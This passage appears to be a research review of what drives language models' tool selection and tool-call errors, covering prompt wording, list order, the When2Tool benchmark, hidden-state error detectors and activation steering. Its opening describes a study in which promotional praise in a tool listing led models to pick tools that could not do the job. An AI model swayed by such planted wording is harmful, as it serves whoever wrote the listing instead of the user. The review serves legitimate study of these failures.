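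Both tools could do the job, so these choices were not errors. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether similar wording could lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the job. Wang gave two small OpenAI models pairs of tools and added uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", to the unsuitable one. If that tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever chose it. If its numerical limit was too low, such as 5 MB for a 300 MB file, praise raised the share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% for GPT-5.4-nano and from 0% to 21% for GPT-5.4-mini. Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the results, and the numerical cases covered just four applications for GPT-5.4-nano and two for GPT-5.4-mini, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the praise clearly caused errors.

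Studies differ on which part of a tool's listing most affects whether a model chooses it. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, gave models sets of five interchangeable tools and replaced parts of the listings with random text. Changing the tools' descriptions shifted the choices most reliably, while changing the descriptions of their parameters had the least effect. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, found that changing the parameters themselves had the largest and most consistent effects. When models chose between two email tools, renaming one tool's `to` field to `recipient_id` reduced its share of selections to between 1% and 10% across five models, while renaming the field to `receiver` left the share at 35% to 51%.

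The two results are compatible because Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled parameter explanations, while Li and colleagues changed parameter names and structure. The models' response to these names was partly reasonable. A field called `recipient_id` suggests an account identifier, but the requests supplied email addresses. When a request included a CC recipient and only one tool had a field for it, all five models chose that tool. A model has no information about what a tool does except the prompt, so sensitivity to the prompt is not in itself a fault.

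### When the order of the list matters

Faghih and colleagues also offered models two tools with identical descriptions. GPT-4.1 correctly used the first on 80.2% of requests and the second on 13.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 76.7% and 0%. Models do not always prefer the first tool. In Wang's trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time.

Blankenstein and colleagues measured such preferences with the total variation distance from an even split:

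bias = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

Here K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of choices that go to tool i. With five tools, the score is 0 if the model chooses them equally often and 0.8 if it always chooses the same one. The score for position bias instead uses the share of choices that go to each place in the list. Across seven models, average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for tools and from 0.17 to 0.50 for positions. Position bias was usually strongest where no tool stood out.

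Order matters much less when only one tool is right. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* tested a list of 15 tools in five different orders and found that accuracy stayed near 100% at every position for instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters. In Wang's experiments, GPT-5.4-nano favoured the first tool by 72 percentage points when the listings were identical and by 0 when a regional or language limit ruled one out. But order had a large effect again when praise accompanied a numerical limit that was too small. List order is therefore a plausible cause of errors mainly when the model misses the difference between the tools.

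The prompt supplies the tools' names and descriptions, but a model's preference between tools can also depend on its training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of information about one language-identification tool. With the same prompts, the model then chose that tool 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%.

### Removing a fault or warning about it

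If the prompt causes an error, changing the prompt should prevent it. In Wang's tests with numerical limits, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials when the other tool's description contained praise, and in 84% without the praise. Listing the limits in separate fields, also without praise, raised the figure to 88%.

Adding a warning was much less effective. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Wang stated in the prompt that some tools were commercial partners. Only one of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, noticeably changed its choices, with its preference for the promoted tool falling by 12 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and tasks, but it suggests that removing the text that causes an error can work when an instruction to resist it does not.

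### Separating the prompt from the model

A 2025 survey in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* proposes two measures for deciding whether factual hallucinations come from the prompt or the model. Prompt sensitivity is how much one model's hallucination rate varies between differently worded prompts, and model variability is how much the rate varies between models given the same prompt.

Suppose two models have the following hallucination rates, and take the difference between two rates as the measure of variation.

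| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 30% |
| Model B | 50% | 70% |

Switching prompts changes each model's result by 20 points, while switching models changes the result by 40 points on either prompt. Prompt 1 is better for both models.

If Model B's rates were 30% and 10% instead, both measures would be 20 points, but neither prompt and neither model would be better overall. The error would come from the combination of prompt and model. The two measures can therefore separate the prompt's influence from the model's only if changing the prompt affects different models similarly. They also depend on which prompts and models researchers include. High model variability does not show whether the models differ because of their training, their size or something else.

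The same prompt about tool use often affects models very differently. When researchers told Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B to use tools sparingly, the smaller model made 77% fewer calls and the larger one only 20% fewer.

### When2Tool: asking for fewer calls

Those figures come from When2Tool, a benchmark that provides the main evidence against prompting as a sufficient remedy for over-calling. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduced it with 18 environments, each of which has its own tools and tasks. They fall into three groups:

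- **Calculation.** An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions or trillions.
- **Knowledge.** An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks for the year of an invented treaty.
- **Following a procedure.** An easy task asks what `print(2+3)` outputs, and a hard one requires tracing a program through many steps.

Three of the environments require a chain of three dependent calls. Without tools, the six models tested solved an average of 69% of easy tasks, 54% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones.

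The researchers compared five versions of the prompt: one required tool use, one gave no instruction about it, one allowed tools only if necessary, one described them as expensive and asked the model to use them sparingly, and one forbade them. With no instruction, the models made between 0.9 and 1.9 calls per task in the 15 simpler environments, including many on easy tasks.

The researchers measured the harm from an instruction by dividing the loss of accuracy by the reduction in calls per task. On medium tasks, the instruction to use tools sparingly lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20.7 percentage points and its calls by 0.86 per task, a loss of about 24 points per call avoided. The loss per call avoided was 17.3 points on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones, so the instruction had removed many calls that the model needed.

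The larger accuracy loss on hard tasks comes partly from the benchmark itself. Qwen3-4B answered about 74% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones correctly without tools, and about 89% of all tasks with them. If tools brought accuracy to 89% at every difficulty level, skipping calls at random would lower accuracy by about 15 points per skipped call on easy tasks and 69 on hard ones. By this rough estimate, the instruction was no better than random skipping on easy tasks, but on hard tasks the model still made some of the calls that mattered most.

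Asking models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting had mixed results. Combined with the instruction to use tools sparingly, it reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy loss on easy tasks from 14.9 points to 6.6, but the loss on hard tasks was still 34.7 points. With no instruction about how often to use tools, asking for this reasoning cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%. The model's output stated an intention to call a tool but almost never included a valid call. These results are good evidence that a prompt can cause a failure, though they give little support for prompting as a remedy.

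Other instructions had effects that their meaning would not predict. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, telling Qwen3-4B that tool use was mandatory reduced its searches from 802 to 367 without changing its accuracy. On the three-step tasks, the same instruction raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 62.4% to 77.8%, because that model had been making too few calls. Prompting can work well, but developers have to test each instruction on each model.

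### Letting a probe choose the sentence

The same researchers developed a remedy that combines a probe with a change to the text. They first had each model answer 900 training tasks without tools and labelled a task as needing a tool if the answer was wrong. They then trained the probe on these labels, using the hidden states of all layers at the last token of the prompt. It detected the need for a tool with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

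When a new request arrives, the probe estimates the probability that the model needs a tool. If the probability is below a threshold, the software starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a statement that a tool is needed. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite.

With a threshold of 0.5, the method reduced tool calls by an average of 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points across the six models. The table compares the method with the instruction to use tools sparingly for five of those models. Each cell gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in the number of calls.

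| Model | Instruction to use tools sparingly | Sentence chosen by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −18.5, −77% | −0.7, −38% |
| Qwen3-14B | −16.3, −54% | −1.3, −45% |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8, −20% | −4.0, −52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.0, −23% | −9.8, −36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.1, −22% | +5.2, −34% |

In the sixth model, Qwen3-1.7B, the instruction lowered accuracy by 18.0 points and the probe method raised it by 0.1.

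The average loss is small, but the models differ widely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the plain instruction worked better, with 81.4% accuracy and 2,868 calls. Neither changing the threshold nor forcing the reply format brought the probe method up to that accuracy, and forcing the format gave 77.9% with 2,969 calls. For Qwen3-32B, the probe method with a lower threshold came within 0.1 points of the instruction's accuracy with 22% fewer calls. The claim that prompting fails therefore holds for the three smaller Qwen models but not for every model in the benchmark.

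### What the probe adds

The remedy's success supports parts of both explanations, because the probe measures an internal state but the remedy works through text. A single sentence at the start of the reply changed many decisions, as expected if the prompt causes the errors. But the right sentence depended on the request, and a fixed instruction can't vary with the request.

Reading hidden states accounts for only part of the advantage over a fixed instruction. In another test with Qwen3-4B, the researchers asked the model whether it could solve each task without tools and used the probability of its answer to choose the sentence. This gave 87.1% accuracy with 0.76 calls per task, compared with 85.7% and 0.82 calls for the instruction to use tools only if necessary, so choosing a sentence for each request helped even without a probe. The probe raised accuracy to 90.4% at the same number of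 calls.

The probe could also be partly detecting how hard a request looks, so it is unclear how much of its signal concerns the model's own abilities. Many hard tasks in When2Tool contain very large numbers or invented names, which a program could recognise from the text. The researchers did not report a baseline that uses only the request.

The researchers trained a second probe to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, without using the model's own successes and failures. At a threshold of 0.7, this probe gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.47 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.46 calls for the original. Labels based on what the model can do seem to help a little, although the second probe also had fewer training examples. Both probes read hidden states, so the comparison cannot replace a text-only baseline. The researchers acknowledge that the original probe may depend on surface cues.

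The signal was weaker on ordinary questions. When the researchers applied the Qwen3-4B probe to six existing question sets without retraining it, its AUROC fell from 0.95 on When2Tool to between 0.67 and 0.80. Some decline is normal on new material, but the AUROC would also fall if the probe had relied on the benchmark's obvious signs of difficulty.

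## Do hidden-state detectors read the error itself?

The When2Tool probe may have relied partly on how hard a request looked, and the same doubt applies to detectors of wrong calls and false answers. A detector would support the internal explanation if it picked up a general sign of error in the hidden states. A detector that picks up the topic, the request's difficulty or the familiarity of a name could still give useful warnings but would reveal little about what went wrong inside the model.

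To test whether a detector reads the error itself, researchers can check whether it beats predictions that ignore the hidden states, and whether it still works on errors and requests unlike those in its training data. Current detectors usually beat such predictions, though by less than their main reported scores suggest, and many lose much of their accuracy on new data.

### A detector that uses the last layer

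Healy and colleagues built detectors for GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B. They chose requests about arithmetic, personal finance, health, sustainability and shopping from Glaive, a public set of conversations that include tool calls. They removed the original call from each conversation and had the model write its own. If the tool's name or any argument differed from the original after normalisation, they labelled the call a hallucination. A correct call that expresses an argument in an unexpected way can therefore get the wrong label.

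The detector takes three vectors from the model's last layer and joins them end to end:

z = [h(first token of the tool's name), average of h over the arguments, h(closing bracket)]

A small neural network turns z into a probability that the tool call is wrong. The model already computes the hidden states while writing the call, so the check adds almost no computation.

The best accuracy was 86%, for GPT-OSS-20B. The first column of figures below is also the accuracy of a program that always guesses "correct".

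| Model | Calls that were correct | Detector's accuracy | Wrong calls it caught | Flagged calls that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 86% | 53% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 73% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen-7B | 83% | 74% | 62% | 34% |

The detector beat the constant guess by about 10 points for GPT-OSS-20B and 16 for Llama-3.1-8B, but did 9 points worse for Qwen-7B. Qwen-7B's hidden states still contain some information about errors, since the detector flagged 62% of wrong calls and only 24% of correct ones. But wrong calls were so rare that false alarms outnumbered the errors caught by about two to one.

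Even these figures may be too high, because they may include calls that the detector was trained on. The class counts for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B each add up to 2,411 calls, the whole dataset, although the researchers set aside only a fifth of it for testing.

Healy and colleagues also tested a method that ignores the hidden states, and it did better overall than their detector. They ran each request three times and checked whether the calls agreed, which gave accuracies of about 94% to 95%. They say their detector has higher recall, but they averaged recall over correct and wrong calls, which makes it equal to accuracy. On wrong calls alone, sampling caught 79% for GPT-OSS-20B and 73% for Llama-3.1-8B, more than the detector did. It caught fewer than the detector only for Qwen-7B, at 45%. The comparison is not exact, because the sampling results for Llama-3.1-8B imply that about 24%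 of the calls were wrong, compared with 43% in the detector's data.

### Eighteen models and three programming languages

Yeats and colleagues tested detectors on many more models, using the benchmark responses they had sorted by type of error. They saved the hidden state at the last token of each call, at every fifth layer, and trained a separate logistic regression for each layer on 70% of the requests. They excluded four of the 18 models for making too many errors. Most of the remaining detectors had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers. AUROC was about 0.06 higher for models with 70 billion parameters than for models with around 8 billion.

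These detectors also beat perplexity, which measures how improbable the model's own tokens were. Perplexity scored an average of 0.62 for the smaller models and 0.80 for the larger ones. The score for any single model is imprecise. The test set for Qwen3-8B, for example, contained only about 25 errors, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.05.

A more serious problem is that models fail much more often on the Java and JavaScript requests than on the Python ones. Qwen3-8B got 96% of the Python requests right, but only 60% of the Java ones and 62% of the JavaScript ones. Java and JavaScript account for 150 of the 750 requests but 59 of the 84 errors. A detector that recognised only the language and flagged every Java or JavaScript request would catch 70% of the errors and leave 86% of the correct calls unflagged. For a yes-or-no detector, AUROC is the average of these two rates, so this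 detector would score 0.78 without any information about the call itself.

The same problem affects the test on new kinds of error. Yeats and colleagues trained detectors on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, then tested them on needless calls, invented names and arguments of the wrong type. They also did the reverse. For many models, the detectors scored above 0.75 in both directions, which the researchers take as a sign that the detectors learned general features of incorrect calls. But a detector that recognised the programming language could also transfer if both groups of errors came mostly from Java and JavaScript. Type errors may have come mostly from those languages, since they made up 4.1% of Qwen3-8B's responses on this benchmark but only 0.03% on about 35,000 requests from Glaive, which are all in Python.

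The Glaive requests are a better test because language cannot explain success there. Detectors for five models scored between 0.92 and 0.98. They might still have learned which tools or topics often lead to errors in that dataset, so the most informative result comes from training on one dataset and testing on the other. In that test, the AUROC for wrong argument values peaked at 0.70 to 0.75, about halfway through the model. This was about 0.10 higher than in the first layers, where the hidden state mostly reflects the words. Some of the signal therefore seems to reflect more than wording, but much of the original score depended on the dataset.

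The mix of errors also matters when comparing models. A detector for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for Hermes-3, a version of the same base model with further training on tool use. That training may have made errors harder to detect, but the mix of errors could also explain the gap. Type errors appeared in 37% of the Llama model's responses and 5% of Hermes-3's, and errors are easier to detect when most are of one kind.

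### How many false alarms?

AUROC does not show how often a detector would interrupt correct calls. When Yeats and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of errors, the detectors also flagged an average of 50% to 60% of correct calls for the smaller models, and about 34% for the largest model in the later layers. Suppose Qwen3-8B makes 1,000 calls, of which 888 are right and 112 are wrong. At the smaller models' average rate, a detector would catch 101 errors and raise between 444 and 533 false alarms.

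Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, proposed a detector that needs no training on labelled errors, only a threshold. It treats the tokens as points in a network, with links whose strength is the attention between them. If W is the table of link strengths and D lists each token's total, the graph Laplacian is

L = D − W

Noël combined this matrix with the hidden states to calculate several measures. One of them, smoothness, is close to 1 when tokens that attend strongly to each other have similar hidden states. At layer 26 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold on smoothness caught 213 of 217 wrong calls in a sample of 1,000. Noël concludes that when the model hallucinates, its attention turns into noise.

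The false alarms undermine this conclusion. Only 23.6% of the flagged calls were wrong, so the threshold must have flagged about 903 calls, including 88% of the correct ones. Flagging 903 calls at random would catch about 196 of the 217 errors. The AUROC of this measure was 0.541, barely better than guessing.

Combinations of five measures did much better, with an AUROC of 0.845 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.900 for Mistral 7B. However, four measures at each of 32 layers give about 265 million possible sets of five, so a search could easily find some that fit one sample by chance. The most sensitive single measure differed between models: smoothness at layer 26 in Llama, entropy at layer 3 in Mistral and smoothness at layer 7 in a small Qwen model. Noël adds that thresholds do not transfer between models or to very different tools. These differences are some evidence against an internal sign of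 error common to all these models.

### What confidence already reveals

A wrong tool call can look normal. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a model is asked how many grand slams Serena Williams has won and calls the right tool with the name "venus williams". They wanted to know whether the model's intermediate layers could reveal such errors.

Their method converts the hidden states at every layer into text, using the same projection as the logit lens, and measures how similar each text is to the final call. For a model with 32 layers, this gives 31 similarity scores. They added the model's confidence, which is the product of the call's token probabilities, excluding fixed formatting tokens. A classifier learned from 1,500 calls to 50 tools to predict whether a call was correct.

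Each method earned 1 point for a correct call, lost 1 for a wrong call, and got 0 for making no call. On Llama3-8B, the best classifier averaged 0.100 points per request, compared with 0.033 for a method that used only the model's confidence, adjusted to match how often the model was right. The layers therefore added useful information. But confidence was still the most important feature, and on tools absent from the training data, the classifiers did no better than adjusted confidence.

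The similarity scores also provide some of the missing evidence about when models settle on a tool call. At some layers, the intermediate text tended to be slightly more similar to the final call when that call was correct. Models may therefore settle on correct calls a little earlier than wrong ones, but the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

*Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?* (Noël, Srinivasan et al., 2026) found confidence much less useful. Across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, tested on Glaive, it reports an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.62 for token probabilities. The detailed results cover only five of the models and include two higher scores, 0.67 for Gemma 4 2B and 0.66 for Phi-4. The Phi-4 score is for the reverse prediction, because that model tended to give wrong calls a higher probability than correct ones. Detectors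 trained on hidden states scored between 0.85 and 0.97 on the same task, so they used information that confidence did not provide.

Sampling also did badly in this study. Agreement among five samples scored between 0.50 and 0.51 for most models, although Healy and colleagues had found that agreement among three was a very good detector. The two papers share three authors and a dataset but tested mostly different models, and the later one doesn't explain why the results differ. It is unclear how well sampling compares with hidden-state detectors.

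Noël and colleagues conclude that the best detector depends on the size of the model, with hidden states working best in the smallest models and measures of attention working best in some larger ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the confidence intervals mostly overlap and the hidden-state detector for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.85 in one experiment and 0.92 in another. On harder requests from the Berkeley benchmark that require several calls, that detector's score fell to 0.68, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 0.83, while a detector that used only attention scored 0.84 for the same model. The hidden-state detector for Llama-3.2-3B still scored 0.90 on these requests.

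### Recall or truth?

The strongest case against reading truth from hidden states comes from factual questions. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that detectors mostly detect whether the model is recalling something about the question's subject. Recall can lead to a false answer as well as a true one.

They give two examples of false answers. A model that has no information about Brenda Johnston may complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" by guessing "Portland". The same model may complete the sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" because it strongly associates his name with that city, where he was not born but which often appears alongside his name.

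To separate the two kinds of error, they blocked attention from the subject's name to the last token and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the predicted answer changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of the 8,787 wrong answers from LLaMA-3-8B, 16% were associated errors. They then trained separate detectors for each kind of error, using equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. The table gives the detectors' AUROC.

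| Detector | LLaMA-3-8B, guesses | LLaMA-3-8B, associated errors | Mistral-7B, guesses | Mistral-7B, associated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, last layer | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

Popularity here means the number of monthly views of the subject's Wikipedia page. It uses no hidden states, yet it detected guesses nearly as well as the probe. Most of the probe's success on guesses could therefore come from detecting how familiar the model is with the subject, which fits the known-name and unknown-name features that Ferrando and colleagues found. Popularity did not help detect associated errors, and the probe was much worse at detecting them than at detecting guesses.

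Training a model to decline questions ran into the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions on which it had guessed. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of questions that had produced associated errors. That is about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly.

The similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows partly from how the researchers defined associated errors. They selected errors in which information from the subject's name strongly affected the output, so this information would be expected to flow strongly in other measurements too. The low detection scores are harder to dismiss, but 0.69 and 0.63 are still above chance, where popularity and probability fail, so they do not show that hidden states contain nothing about truth. The probe also used the last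 layer, at the token just before the answer, and other studies have found a stronger signal in earlier layers.

Tool-call detectors may have a similar blind spot. When a model calls `send_sms` to send an email, it may be following a strong habit, and its hidden states may look much like those of a correct call. The tool-call detectors described above group errors by form or not at all, so their scores do not show how well they detect errors of habit.

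### How much the text gives away

Popularity is only one of the clues available without hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compared hidden-state probes with classifiers that used features of the prompt, such as the question's category. The probes were 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best of these classifiers at predicting whether an answer would be correct, but 2.5 points less accurate on obscure questions alone. Both differences are within the variation between test samples.

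The same probes were much better at predicting refusals. The paper's explanation is that a refusal is the model's own decision, so the late hidden states must contain it, while correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world. The comparison with the baseline is strict because the baseline used each question's category, and accuracy ranged from 19.5% to 62.2% across categories. A monitoring program might not have such clean category labels.

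*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that a classifier using ten features of the written answer matched or beat hidden-state probes. It also found that rough automatic rules for marking answers right or wrong can create a signal that probes detect, even when tested on other datasets. For example, if a marking rule tends to reject long answers, a probe can succeed by detecting length.

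Answer length may explain part of the performance of *HARP*, a detector by Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) with an AUROC of up to 0.93 on factual questions, where the best alternative scored 0.85 or less. The detector scores each token and uses the highest score for the whole answer, so longer answers have more chances of a high score. Hu, Tu and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer in wording or meaning. If longer answers were also more likely to fail this rule, length would account for part of the result. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would test this.

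Other results do show a signal beyond the text. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* includes a test in which the model reads a claim about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. The claims were worded so that they did not reveal whether they were true, and a classifier that saw only the claim scored 0.50. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, the probe's score fell to 0.58. The probe therefore detected errors mainly when the model could work out part of the answer.

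*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) also found a strong signal after ruling out some simple clues. A probe on the hidden state before the first word of the answer separated questions that Llama-3.1-8B knew from those it got wrong in all eight attempts, with an AUROC of 0.953. Question length scored at most 0.58, and the popularity of the question's subject at most 0.60. Popularity was far less useful here than in Cheang and colleagues' data, so the value of such clues depends heavily on the questions. However, this probe detects whether the model has the knowledge to answer, and the test excluded questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

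Researchers can also measure directly what hidden states add to other information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first combined everything available from the output of a Qwen and a Llama model, then added the hidden states. This raised the AUROC by 0.029 and 0.060 on multiple-choice questions, but by only 0.002 and 0.004 on a task where errors depended on whether an identifier existed in a database. That task left little room for improvement because the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen.

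### What happens on new datasets

If hidden states contained one general sign of error, a detector built on one set of questions should work on another. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, tested this in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They presented the model with 50 questions, each with its right answer and several wrong ones, and calculated a mean difference:

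d = average of [h(question with right answer) − average of h(question with each wrong answer)]

They scored each new answer by taking the dot product of d and the answer's hidden state. In a multiple-choice test, they picked the answer with the highest score and compared this method with picking the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

A direction calculated from school science questions raised accuracy on other science questions by 10 to 32 percentage points. In three of the models, they also tried the same direction on other tasks:

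- **Other school subjects.** Accuracy rose in eight of nine cases, by up to 22 points.
- **Common misconceptions.** Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 5 to 13 points. A direction calculated from TruthfulQA itself raised it by 38 to 45 points.
- **Sensible endings.** On a test of choosing the most natural ending for a passage, accuracy fell by 11 to 27 points.

The directions for different tasks were mostly close to perpendicular. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that models have several separate notions of a correct answer. This agrees with earlier work by Orgad and colleagues, who found that probes transferred only between similar tasks. Each direction may instead reflect differences in style between right and wrong answers within one test. In either case, the detector does not rely on a universal sign of error.

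The method also failed when the model wrote its own answers. Armstrong and colleagues had a model write five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the science direction to choose one. The chosen answer was correct for 35.3% of questions, slightly fewer than the 36.0% the model got right by default. Picking a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. They blame the change from short, uniform answers to longer ones of varying form.

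*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about written answers. Many earlier studies used artificial lists of true and false sentences. Servedio and colleagues confirmed some of their findings with more realistic sentences, but found them hard to extend to text that the models generated themselves.

Hu and colleagues report much better transfer. When trained on TriviaQA, their detector did almost as well on a set of web-search questions as when trained on that set. Both sets contain factual questions with short answers, so detectors may still transfer only between similar tasks. The drop that Yeats and colleagues found between two sets of tool calls suggests that even similar tasks can differ enough to weaken transfer.

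### Why studies disagree about depth

Some researchers detect errors from the last layer, while others find the clearest signal about halfway through the model. The table shows that they differed in both what they looked for and where.

| Study | What the detector predicts | Tokens used | Layers compared | Best depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and colleagues | Wrong tool call | The call | Last layer only | Not tested |
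| Yeats and colleagues | Wrong tool call | End of the call | Every fifth layer | Middle to late; 50–60% on a new dataset |
| Subramani and colleagues | Correct tool call | The call | All | Second half more useful than first |
| *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* | Whether the model knows the answer | Just before the answer | All | 50–69% |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Which supplied answer is right | End of the answer | From about 60% to 90% | 56–70% |
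| Hu and colleagues | False answer | Every token of the answer | Last layer only | Not tested |

Differences in which layers the researchers compared explain part of the disagreement. Healy et al. and Hu et al. used only the last layer for detection, so their results show that it contains a signal but not that the signal is strongest there. Armstrong et al. started at about 60% of the model's depth, so they could not have found a peak much earlier.

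The choice of token could explain more of it. Just before an answer, the middle layers contain much of the information the model can retrieve about the subject, enough to predict whether it can answer correctly. At the end of a tool call, the next token is often a fixed marker. The last layers prepare that token and may drop information about the arguments, so the signal could fade before the final layer. At the start of the tool's name, by contrast, the model is still selecting a tool, so the last layers should contain information about that selection. The late-layer peak in Yin and colleagues' discrimination scores may likewise depend on their use of tokens from the reply.

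The choice of token seems to matter little within the last layer. Healy and colleagues tried ten ways of combining Qwen-7B's last-layer hidden states, including one that used only the final token, and the AUROC stayed between 0.716 and 0.721. They did not repeat this comparison at other layers, where the choice of token could matter more.

The task and the labels can also move the peak. Noël and colleagues count an output as a hallucination whenever their software cannot parse it. Such errors are visible in the text, so a detector could find them at almost any layer. Detecting a wrong city in a well-formed call requires the model to have related the argument to the request, which takes more layers. Testing within one dataset can hide this difference, because clues such as the programming language are available from the first layers and keep scores high at every layer. When Yeats and colleagues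 tested detectors on a new dataset, many of those clues no longer helped, and a peak appeared about halfway through the layers.

An experiment could separate these explanations by training detectors at every layer and on several tokens, using one model and one set of calls. It would need separate labels for different types of error and a test set with new tools. If the layer with the most accurate detector changed with the token, the disagreement would be mainly about which token to read. There would probably be no single "error layer" if that layer changed with the type of error.

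Even an accurate detector in the last layer reveals little about what causes errors, because a hidden state there affects only the choice of the next token. Hu and colleagues built their detector from the roughly 5% of directions that have the least effect on token scores. When they removed these directions, the model's preferred tokens stayed at the top of the ranking. The detector therefore uses a signal that can hardly influence the answer in the last layer. The same information may be present in earlier layers, where it could contribute to the error.

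## Does changing the activations correct the error?

A detector can be accurate even when the signal it uses has little influence on the output. Researchers therefore change the activations to find out whether an internal difference causes an error or only reflects a choice the model has already made, and whether acting on that difference leads to correct decisions. Steering can make a model call a tool, stop it from calling one, or switch it to a different tool, and in the middle layers it changes more than the next word. But it also turns correct decisions into wrong ones, and the most promising results come from methods that first predict which requests the model will get wrong.

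### Switching one tool for another

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, the researchers made a vector for each tool by averaging hidden states over two or three requests that should lead to it. They took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, just before the tool's name would begin. To switch a call from one tool to another, they added the difference between the two tools' vectors, multiplied by a strength α.

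They tested all 210 ordered pairs of 15 tools, with α = 0.7 at the last layer. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, the output contained the target tool's full name for 56% to 78% of pairs with steering and at most 1% without it. Most target tools did not suit the request, so these rates measure how well steering controls the tool name, not the accuracy of the calls.

Many of the failures come from the tools' names. Four of the 15 names begin with `get`, including `get_weather` and `get_news`. Changing the last layer at one token affects only the next token, so steering a weather request towards `get_news` raises the score of `get`, which the model was already going to write. The model then completes the name as `get_weather`. Steering therefore can't switch the 12 pairs in which both names begin with `get`. When the request is for one of the other 11 tools, steering can produce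 only one of the four `get` tools, because the model completes `get` the same way each time. This excludes another 33 pairs. The three best models switched 161 to 163 of the remaining 165.

An earlier abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reported much higher rates, 93% to 100% for models with at least 4 billion parameters. The original scoring checked only the start of the tool's name, so a call to `get_weather` could count as a successful switch to `get_news`. The scoring method matters even more with a long tool list. With 150 tools, the three models tested scored close to 100% on the start of the name but only 20% to 25% on the full name.

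Steering was also weaker in realistic settings. It produced the target name in 31% to 53% of trials that used tools from real applications and newly worded requests. It switched 31% to 43% of calls in recorded customer-service conversations.

### Why success in the last layer proves little

In the last layer, steering could work just by raising the score of one token. Each token has its own row of output weights, so adding a vector that points along the row for `send` raises the score of `send`, whatever the request was. The researchers called the direction of this row the output direction and compared their steering vectors with it.

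At the last layer, the two were hard to tell apart. Forcing the first token of the target's name switched more calls than steering did. When the researchers removed the part of the steering vector that lay along the output direction and rescaled the remainder to the vector's original length, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched.

In the middle layers, however, the same removal left 92% to 100% of the switches intact. At the layer with the clearest difference, the steering vector switched 51 to 140 pairs and the output direction only 2 to 63, depending on the model and the format of the tool list. The middle-layer vector therefore carries part of the choice of tool before that choice becomes a score for a particular word. The earlier abstract attributed the effect almost entirely to the output direction, which now seems right only for the end of the network.

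The steering vector is still only part of the mechanism. When the researchers patched the difference between two requests' hidden states, the component along this vector accounted for 30% to 84% of the full patch's effect. Steering was also weaker in the middle layers, where it switched 25% to 52% of calls on reworded requests, compared with 55% to 69% at the last layer.

This comparison matters for any finding about late layers because two runs that are about to produce different words must differ in their last hidden states. A vector built from that difference can change the output even if an earlier layer determined it. The late-layer signal that Yin and colleagues found could reflect such a difference. A fairer test would remove the part of the signal that lies along the output directions of the likely next words, then check whether the rest still separates the runs. It would also steer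 at an earlier layer.

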